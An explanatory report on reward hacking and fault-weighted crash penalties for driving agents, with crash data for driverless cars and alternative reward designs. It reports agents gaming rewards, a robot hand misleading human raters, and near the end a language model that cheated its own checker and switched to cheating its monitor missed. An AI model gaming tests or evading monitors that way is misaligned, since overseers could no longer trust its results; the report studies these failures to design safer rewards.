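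Sometimes a designer leaves out a limit that seems too obvious to write down. Researchers trained a controller to hold hot plasma in place inside a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, by adjusting its magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. When the physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, the team removed those coils from the controller's possible actions and retrained it, so they didn't have to set a penalty for mechanical strain. A driving engineer could similarly prevent an agent from reversing on a busy road.

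The rules for ending a run can also limit behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise. Simulations of walking robots usually stop when the robot's body drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for varied ways of walking, which they described by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They expected zero foot contact to be impossible, but the robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. This was a useful discovery for researchers who wanted variety, but it would be a failure if they had wanted a robot that walks, and the height limit would rule it out. Ending a drive at a crash has a similar role.

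### Events that only look right

Other agents exploit the way a designer detects success. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgments as the reward. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. The clips showed the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

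This closely parallels a fault classifier that judges crashes from images. The people were competent and had the right idea of a successful grasp, but the picture did not contain enough information to apply it. ROAD's still images have the same limit, so more accurate labels would not help much.

In an older experiment with real electronics, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects designs, to make a circuit that produces a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second. Their score measured the signal over only 2 milliseconds. One circuit got a nearly perfect score without producing a steady signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. A longer measurement would have exposed the problem. A fault test that examines only the moment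 of contact also covers too short a period.

Learned judges can fail even without a narrow camera view. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, using a classifier to decide which answers were unsafe. The search also found prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the classifier's scores with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool. A fault classifier faces the same risk when an agent produces crashes unlike any in the classifier's training examples.

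### Simulators with openings

A reward can describe the goal correctly and still produce strange behaviour if the simulated world has gaps. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many roboticists use. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. In early versions the playing area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

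The agents then found errors in the simulator's physics. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not touching the ground. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Changing the reward would have been the wrong fix, since it already rewarded the hiding and seeking that the researchers wanted.

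Agents can also exploit errors in simulators that are neural networks. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. In some runs, the agent moved in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. Those movements don't stop the monsters in the real game, so the policy would fail there. The same could happen to a driving agent trained among learned models of other drivers.

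### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be certain that a higher score will never mean worse behaviour. They compare the true reward, which describes what the designer wants, with the proxy, which is the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if two policies A and B exist such that

proxy return of B > proxy return of A, but true return of B < true return of A

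Moving from A to B then raises the training score and makes the behaviour worse.

The paper's main result is that almost every pair of rewards is hackable if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is calculated by multiplying how often the agent takes each action in each situation by the reward for doing so, then adding up the results. The two rewards weight these frequencies differently, so outside the exceptions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies with close to the best proxy score does not prevent hacking, because such changes are still possible.

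Suppose a designer wants the agent to avoid all the crashes it could have prevented, but the fault test wrongly excuses some of them. Then

true return = proxy return − C × (expected number of wrongly excused crashes)

where C is the full crash penalty. With C at 20, a sharp lane change that earns 1 extra point and adds a 10% chance of a wrongly excused crash raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.

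The theorem does not support uniform penalties, because a uniform penalty is also a hackable proxy if the designer wants to penalise only the crashes that the agent caused. An agent that refuses to cross a busy junction could improve its score by avoiding crashes that would not have been its fault, while doing its job worse.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a nontrivial proxy that never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The designer's own proxy may still do so. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never puts a worse result above a better one. Rewarding it only for the attic does, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if together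 they matter no more than any single room it includes. Waiving a crash penalty violates that condition, because a crash matters far more than the few points of progress still rewarded.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never find the only harmful policy, and the theorem doesn't measure how much harm would result. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Agents therefore don't always exploit a flawed reward, though these experiments don't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

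*Correlated Proxies* uses a less demanding test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. Given a proxy that agrees reasonably well with the true reward under some existing policy, such as ordinary human driving, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the existing policy. For a fault-weighted penalty, this leads to the more practical question of whether the new agent does more harm than the drivers or software it would replace. In ROAD, agents with the fault-weighted penalty crashed less often than those with the uniform one. If total crashes are the true measure and the uniform-penalty agents are the existing policy, that result gives no sign of hacking, although the ROAD agents were probably far from the best policy for their reward.

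### Which flaws a fault test can have

All the cases above fit into four groups, and a fault-weighted reward can have a flaw from each:

| Flaw | Earlier example | What it could look like with a fault-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing term | The bicycle that rode in circles | The agent loses nothing for the harm done in an excused crash |
| Misjudged event | The hand in front of the object | The agent creates a danger early and looks innocent at the moment of contact |
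| Exploitable simulator | The seekers riding on boxes | Simulated drivers fail to brake, which produces crashes that the test excuses |
| Badly weighted trade-off | The junction reward that allows a crash in every sixth or seventh crossing | A low share of responsibility makes a small crash penalty even smaller |

Misjudged events are the most direct risk, because a fault test exists to decide what kind of event a crash was. The loopholes that Gran Turismo Sophy found in its fault rules are probably examples of this. The gripper and radio examples suggest checking what evidence the test receives before trying to improve its accuracy on that evidence. A test that includes each car's speed and the five seconds before a crash gives an agent fewer ways to appear not at fault.

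Even a perfectly accurate test would not supply the missing term, so the designer has to decide separately how much an injury should matter when the agent is not to blame.

Bad weighting is the easiest flaw to find in advance, since the indifference calculation needs only the reward formula and a few assumptions about a typical trip. The same calculation would show whether an agent gets more reward by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it. Simulator flaws are harder to anticipate. Even the people who built the hide-and-seek world didn't know that an agent could ride a box. A designer can look for such flaws by testing the trained agent among a different set of simulated drivers.

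## Fault and crash patterns of driverless cars on public roads

Other drivers cause most of the serious crashes involving driverless cars on US roads, so counting only crashes where the driverless car was at fault leaves most of them out. In some of the omitted crashes, the driverless car still made a mistake, such as stopping in a bad place. A car can also break the law dangerously without crashing. The crash record can show what a fault-only measure would miss, but it can't show whether a fault-weighted reward caused any of this behaviour, because companies publish little about their training rewards.

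### How crash reports record fault

Since 2021, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. California has since 2014 required companies testing such cars to report crashes on its own form, OL316. The companies fill in both reports themselves, and neither contains an official finding of fault, so researchers usually have to infer fault from the company's written account.

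Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged whether the automated car struck the other party, whether it was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, for each of 736 crashes reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US car insurers.

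The striking car is not always the main contributor to a crash. Of the 53 front-to-rear crashes that seemed serious enough to report, the automated car was the striking vehicle in about three, but the researchers thought it was or might have been the main contributor in about seven. So in at least four crashes, they suspected an automated car that had been hit from behind. A test like NAVSIM's, which doesn't count contact from behind against the car, probably would not have counted those crashes against it.

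The companies' accounts can also mislead a fault classifier. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the accounts and decide which vehicle struck the other, and told it to consider only the geometry of the contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points recorded elsewhere in the report showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The model's answer matched in only 7 of them, and Jang attributes the mismatches to how the companies framed the events. A fault classifier trained on these accounts could learn the companies' point of view.

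### How often other drivers hit them from behind

Teoh and colleagues also compared crash rates for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, with those of human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and human drivers covered about 222 billion. Both figures leave out motorways.

| Crash serious enough to report to police | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
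|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 40% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% lower than the human rate to 3% higher.

Waymo's cars are hit from behind at a lower rate than human-driven cars, but these hits make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes in this comparison (20% versus 11%) because Waymo has reduced other crashes by more. The shares alone could easily mislead a reader into thinking that driverless cars attract rear-end crashes.

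Jang's comparison doesn't use mileage, so it includes companies that don't publish any. Among rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash between two of them has one driver who hits and one who is hit. Without the largest operator, the ratio was about one to seven, but the remaining data were too sparse to say much about the other companies.

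Waymo publishes newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company pays for and produces this analysis itself. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same cities, adjusts them for the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. These front-to-rear figures combine the crashes in which Waymo's car did the striking with those in which another vehicle struck it:

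| Severity | Waymo front-to-rear crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | Difference for all crash types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 88 | 169 | −48% | −82% |
| An airbag deployed | 34 | 57 | −41% | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404.

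### Does their driving provoke these crashes?

Older crash counts seem to fit a common suspicion that driverless cars surprise the driver behind by braking too abruptly or hesitating where a human driver would go. Of the 322 crashes in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), 33% were rear-end crashes with a stopped lead vehicle and another 11% were rear-end crashes with a slowing one. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites earlier work in which automated cars were more prone to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than when a person was driving. But test drivers don't switch modes at random, so the two modes may be used in different traffic.

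Companies report trivial contacts that human drivers ignore, which makes the raw count of rear-end crashes much too high but doesn't explain their large share. Until June 2025, NHTSA's order covered any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report, and Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. But front-to-rear crashes made up 33% of the serious crashes, close to their 36% share of all 736.

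Differences in exposure may explain more. In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's serious crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' serious crashes. A taxi on busy city streets probably has another car close behind it more often. Waymo's adjustment for location should remove some of this difference from its own figures, but it doesn't measure how closely other cars follow.

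The share of crashes in which the car is hit from behind would probably rise even if driverless cars braked exactly as people do. A car with sensors covering every direction can avoid most crashes at intersections, but it can do much less to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it.

Jang tested whether abrupt braking was distorting the rear-end figures by checking whether driverless cars were unusually likely to be stationary at impact. They were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars in the same position, and Jang concludes that the data show no such distortion. This is a weak test because a car that brakes hard for no good reason may still be moving when the next car hits it, and driverless cars were moving more often than human-driven ones.

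Reading individual reports gives a better idea of how many crashes the car's driving could have provoked. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
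|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Abrupt or hesitant driving probably doesn't explain most of the 25 crashes in the first and last rows, but it could have contributed to some of the other 23. The review identified a couple of possible cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. One Waymo stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, which may not have existed. Another started to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights. These details come from Waymo's own reports, so the true number of cases could be higher.

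The evidence therefore counts against driverless cars provoking many rear-end crashes, though they may provoke a few. If they often did, other drivers would probably hit them more often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, but the best estimate is that they hit driverless cars less often. The average human driver also brakes late and looks at a phone, however, so a driverless car that drove more smoothly might be hit even less. To test whether hard braking contributes to these crashes, a researcher could compare how hard driverless cars braked before being rear-ended with how hard they braked in similar situations where another car was equally close behind but no crash followed. None of these studies makes that comparison, which would need the companies' driving data.

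### Mistakes that a contact test leaves out

The worst driverless-car mistakes in the Understanding AI review were mostly stops in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles passed it safely, but a fifth swung out and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

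Nothing touched the Waymo in this crash, so a fault rule that begins with the agent's first contact would not apply. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes of this kind. The company says police databases don't count a vehicle that nobody hit, so including these crashes would make its rate look too high compared with the human rate.

A stationary car would usually not be blamed for a collision. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary at impact in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Under NAVSIM's test, none of these stationary cars would be at fault. Many were probably waiting innocently, but in at least one of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, the Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the publication that one could ask whether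 stopping there was lawful, or whether a taxi driver would have done the same.

Excused crashes can also be serious. Understanding AI describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the rear of a Waymo as it turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Even if the motorcyclist was entirely to blame, an agent whose penalty was fully waived would not learn whether signalling earlier or turning more gradually might have prevented the crash.

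### What liability claims measure

Insurance claims offer another way to estimate fault, since people generally claim against the driver they think was responsible. Waymo (2024) describes them as a proxy for at-fault collisions. The company produced its study with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers and supplied the human baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Its cars had driven 25.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin:

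| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference | Difference from drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | −88% | −86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | −92% | −90% |

The expected numbers of claims come from a Waymo statement quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo Is Safer Than Even the Most Advanced Human-Driven Vehicles*. The last column comes from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The newer cars date from 2018 to 2021, and many have features such as automatic emergency braking. An earlier study by the same partners, covering 3.8 million miles, also found large reductions.

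A claim is an allegation, and both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the study, but the reductions are too large for a few disputed cases to reverse. More importantly, liability claims cover only part of the harm. At the rate Teoh and colleagues measured, other drivers would have hit Waymo's cars from behind about seven times over 25.3 million miles, in crashes serious enough to report. Because the law presumes that the rear driver was negligent, most of those claims would go to the other driver's insurer. They would not appear among Waymo's eleven claims, even if its car had braked for no reason.

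### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) in October 2025, after media reports of the incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

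Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes classified cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and drove them on to clear the road. Waymo changed the software in November so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for the bus.

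The filing shows how a reasonable aim, keeping out of other people's way, can override a more important one after a change elsewhere in the software. It doesn't describe a general decision to make the cars more assertive, and it doesn't link the feature to a reward.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions, so a crash penalty would have been zero every time, with or without a fault weight. An agent could learn to wait from such a penalty only if children stepped out in front of it often enough in training and the fault rule blamed it for hitting them. The original PDMS formula would favour passing the bus. A smooth plan that passes safely and makes full progress scores 1, while one that waits and makes no progress scores 7/12, or about 0.58.

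The November change did not end the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but police don't see every violation, and the first known case in Waymo's recall filing didn't lead to a citation.

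The immediate cause of at least one of the later incidents was different, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting, so a policy trained to copy the traffic in that scene would have learned to pass it too.

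## Reward designs meant to resist exploitation

If a driving agent gets no penalty for crashes that the fault test excuses, it can exploit any mistake in the test. Designers can penalise every crash, penalise danger before contact, limit how often crashes may happen, or look for mistakes in the test. Several of these ideas have not yet been tested in driving experiments.

### A minimum penalty for every crash

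The simplest repair is to subtract a minimum penalty c for every collision, plus a further penalty C multiplied by the agent's share of responsibility f. Gran Turismo Sophy's engineers settled on a version of this. Ignoring any reward the agent loses when a drive ends, it does better by going ahead at a junction when the crash probability p is low enough that

p < w / (c + fC)

where w is the reward it loses by waiting. Both penalties in this table take 20 points from a fully responsible agent, and w is 2:

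| Agent's share of responsibility | Fault-weighted only (C = 20) | Minimum plus fault (c = 5, C = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16% |
| 0 | No limit | 40% |

A 40% crash risk is still far too high for a real road, but the designer can now lower it by raising the minimum penalty, c. An agent with no responsibility accepts (c + C)/c times as much risk as a fully responsible one, which is four times as much here. With c and C both at 100, the limit is 1% for a fully responsible agent and 2% for one with no responsibility. However, a high minimum again takes many points from the agent for crashes it could not have prevented, which fault weighting was supposed to avoid.

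The minimum penalty also reduces what an agent gains from a wrong verdict. The sharp lane change earned 1 extra point at a 10% risk of a wrongly excused crash. A minimum of 5 points reduces that gain to half a point on average, so the agent still has an incentive to make the lane change. A minimum above 10 points would remove it.

A flat minimum gives an agent no reason to brake once a crash is certain, so the penalty should also grow with severity. A common measure is Δv, the change in a road user's speed at impact. Li and Okhrin calculate it from the masses of the two parties:

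Δv of A = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. A penalty based on the agent's own change in speed (Δv) would be as small as for a minor bump, so the designer should use the larger of the two values. Suppose the penalty is (c + fC)(1 + Δv), with c = 5, and the agent has no responsibility for the crash (f = 0). If it brakes enough to cut Δv from 8 to 4 m/s, it loses 25 points instead of 45.

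The collision term in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a fixed part and a part that grows with the acceleration at impact, both multiplied by a weight for the type of object. The reward also includes a bonus for braking early for hazards, so an agent might learn to create hazards to collect it.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity but did not include it in the reward. Among agents trained by self-play alone, 23.3% of at-fault collisions had a Δv above 15 mph, compared with 2.0% among agents whose training also kept them close to human driving. The lower figure probably represents a single crash. Both groups had the same flat collision penalty, so the results show that severity is worth measuring but not whether penalising it works. Nobody seems to have trained a road-driving agent on a penalty that combines a minimum,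 a share of responsibility and severity.

### Penalising risk before a crash

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that crashes into an obstacle because waiting behind it would lose more points. They argue that changing the reward weights does not fully solve this, because a reward that penalises only the collision ignores the risky actions before it.

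The paper's own reward has no penalty for running out of time, but a stationary agent still loses 0.125 points per step for being below its desired speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever would lose 12.5 points. A crash loses at least 25, so hitting the obstacle no longer scores better than waiting. The crash penalty rises from 25 points at a standstill to 50 at the top speed of 6 m/s, regardless of who caused the crash.

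The main addition is a penalty of up to 1 point a step for being too close to a vehicle or obstacle, as much as the agent earns from a step at top speed. Half of the penalty depends on a fixed clearance. The other half uses the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) safe distance, or the time to collision when two vehicles' paths cross. With the settings used, an agent following another car at 6 m/s should leave about 7.4 m. The RSS half of the penalty is at its maximum on contact, about 78% of that at half the safe distance, and 6% at the full distance.

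This design uses the distances from RSS but not its rules on blame, so the agent has no fault verdict to exploit. An agent that pulls out in front of a car and stops just before impact loses points throughout the approach, even if NAVSIM's fault test would excuse the crash.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Each cell shows the result without the risk penalty and then with it:

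| Traffic density | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% | 72% → 79% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% | 60% → 71% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% | 52% → 63% |

Collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, and the agents also made more progress. But the share of drives that left the road rose by nearly 10 percentage points, offsetting close to half of the improvement. The agents may have been steering away from other cars to escape the risk penalty, although leaving the road lost them 50 reward points. The risk penalty also changes which policy is best, since the agent never regains the lost points when the danger ends. An agent in dense traffic could lose many points because other drivers keep cutting in.

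Li and Okhrin use Δv to estimate the harm in their risk cost, which combines the average risk to everyone involved, the inequality between those risks, and the worst possible harm. They give pedestrians and cyclists no special priority in this cost, but the harm formula accounts for their low mass. For comparison, they trained other agents on a "selfish" cost that counts only the risk to the agent's own car.

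In most versions the cost has a limit. Training gives the cost more weight while the agent exceeds the limit and less weight once it complies. The table shows average risks in 75 unseen traffic scenes, using the strictest limit where there was one:

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the agent's car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk to everyone, as an ordinary penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
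| Risk to everyone, with a limit | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| The same, with rare dangerous moments replayed more often | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish cost, with a limit and the same replay | 0.099 | 0.041 |

The limit did no better than an ordinary penalty until training also replayed rare dangerous moments more often. Even the selfish cost protected other people, presumably because most collisions endanger both sides. The figures vary widely between scenes. They also come from the same risk formula used to train the agents, so an error in it would affect both the training and the test.

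### Limits instead of penalties

With an ordinary crash penalty, an agent can accept more crashes if it gains enough progress. A constraint instead gives crashes their own limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* applies this to a planner trained on NAVSIM scenes by adapting GRPO, the method that tuned ReCogDrive:

1. The designer writes each requirement as a yes-or-no test and sets a maximum failure rate. Here plans may fail each of three tests (no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, and driving in the correct direction) at most 1% of the time.
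2. NAVSIM scores each plan in a group for driving quality and checks it against the tests.
3. The program standardises each score separately, relative to the group's average and spread.
4. It adds the results together, using one weight for driving quality and a negative weight for each kind of failure. Training makes plans with a high total more likely.
5. If the planner fails a test too often, the program raises that test's weight. If it fails less often than the limit allows, the weight falls.

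The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the program adds the scores first and then standardises the total, each score's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group. With equal weights, a progress score with a standard deviation of 0.3 would count three times as much as a collision score with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the collision weight would also change the scale of the other scores' contributions.

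The researchers tested the planners on a harder set of scenes, some real and some synthetic. The overall score is that of NAVSIM's second version:

| Training | No at-fault collision, real scenes | Stayed on drivable area, real scenes | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the gated score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
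| GRPO with fixed weights chosen by hand | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constrained PPO | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Constraints clearly outperformed gates and fixed weights here, but most of the gain came from staying on the road. Constrained GRPO barely changed the at-fault score and never reached the 0.99 target, scoring 0.853 on synthetic scenes. Constrained PPO avoided at-fault collisions better but made less progress.

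An agent can also learn to fail about as often as a limit allows. In a simple grid game from the same study, the agent's failure rates rose towards the permitted 1%. For four-second driving scenes, a 1% limit permits one at-fault collision every 400 seconds on average, or about every seven minutes. Collisions that the fault test excuses don't count towards this limit. A designer could add a separate limit on all collisions, but this experiment did not include one.

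*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) keeps the same collision penalty for every agent and uses responsibility only to decide which agents must reduce their risk most. Its agents control several cars merging onto a motorway. For each possible action, a model predicts many futures and averages the worst of them. An agent's responsibility is the extra risk of its actual action compared with a safer reference policy. Lower risk to one car cannot cancel higher risk to another. In dense simulated traffic, the crash rate was 56% lower than the best alternative's.

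This definition has a possible loophole, because the reference policy stays close to what the agent already does. Suppose an agent can take a risky action with a risk of 1 or a safe one with a risk of 0, and the setting that controls the pull towards safety is 1. If the agent currently takes each action half the time, the reference policy takes the risky one 27% of the time, and choosing it gives the agent a responsibility of 0.73. If the agent already takes the risky action 99% of the time, the reference policy takes it about 97% of the time, and the responsibility falls to 0.03. An agent with an established habit of taking the risky action would therefore be assigned almost no responsibility for it, although the collision penalty and a separate safety limit still apply.

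### Ranked rules and traffic law

A designer can also rank objectives so that no gain on a minor one makes up for failing a major one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this approach for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a drive violates it, and the designer ranks the rules by priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives examples of rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in lane and reaching the goal.

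*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines drive A as at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A violates more, A violates a higher-priority rule less. Crossing a lane line to avoid a pedestrian is therefore better than staying in lane and hitting them, however large the lane violation. Some rules may have no order between them, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of protecting property and protecting animals. If one drive is better for property and the other for animals, the rulebook may not rank the two drives.

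If a reward design ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding harm, the agent should prefer a severe crash that is not its fault to a light scrape that is. Ranking harm avoidance first removes that preference, but fault then affects the agent's choice only between plans that would do equal harm.

Strict ranking is also difficult to use in reinforcement learning. If any collision risk outranks progress, the best policy may be to stay parked. Abouelazm and colleagues took their structure from rulebooks but therefore turned the ranks into weights, so their agent could trade objectives against one another. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores of whichever traffic rules apply, so when both apply, completely failing to yield to a pedestrian lowers the average no more than completely failing to signal.

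The priority order of the rules can come from human judgments. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a program that swaps the priorities of two groups of rules, keeps the swap whose resulting order best matches people's preferences between drives, and repeats this until no swap helps. The adjusted rulebooks matched people's choices significantly better than the original, but this doesn't show what an agent would learn from the ranking.

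Someone still has to write the rules, and traffic law contains hundreds of them. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn 310 Chinese legal provisions into driving requirements. They label each provision with the conditions under which it applies, such as a work zone or a T-junction. When a scene meets all of a provision's conditions, the model lists what the car must and must not do.

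The model's answers scored 0.733 out of 1 for required behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, measured by word overlap with requirements written by people. The best alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390. Word overlap is a weak test of legal accuracy because one missing "not" hardly changes the score. A wrongly added condition can also stop a rule from applying where it should, which would give a trained agent another exemption to exploit.

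Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a car against these requirements as it drives. At a competition, 20 self-driving systems drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 situations designed to provoke violations. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

A reward based on such a monitor could penalise a car for passing a stopped school bus even if no child was hurt. However, Jian and colleagues did not train a driving agent on their requirements, and an agent that obeys every written rule can still drive carelessly.

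### Testing the fault test

A larger penalty for detected at-fault crashes may only push an agent towards crashes that go undetected. The clearest evidence comes from a language model that Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained on number puzzles in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model returned both a solution and the program that checks it, so it could cheat by making the check always pass, deleting the check on how often it used each number, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first method.

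When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped using that method entirely. Instead, it deleted the check on the numbers in about 26% of its answers, up from 1.6% before this training. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. A driving agent penalised only for at-fault crashes could likewise switch to an exploit that the penalty doesn't cover.

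Ward and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and add two sets of parameters to the model. Answers that a monitor flags as cheating update only one set, which they delete after training. This reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor could not detect. They also trained the model on separate coding problems that taught no cheating, so a driving version would probably need scenes where no false exemption applies. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a driving policy.

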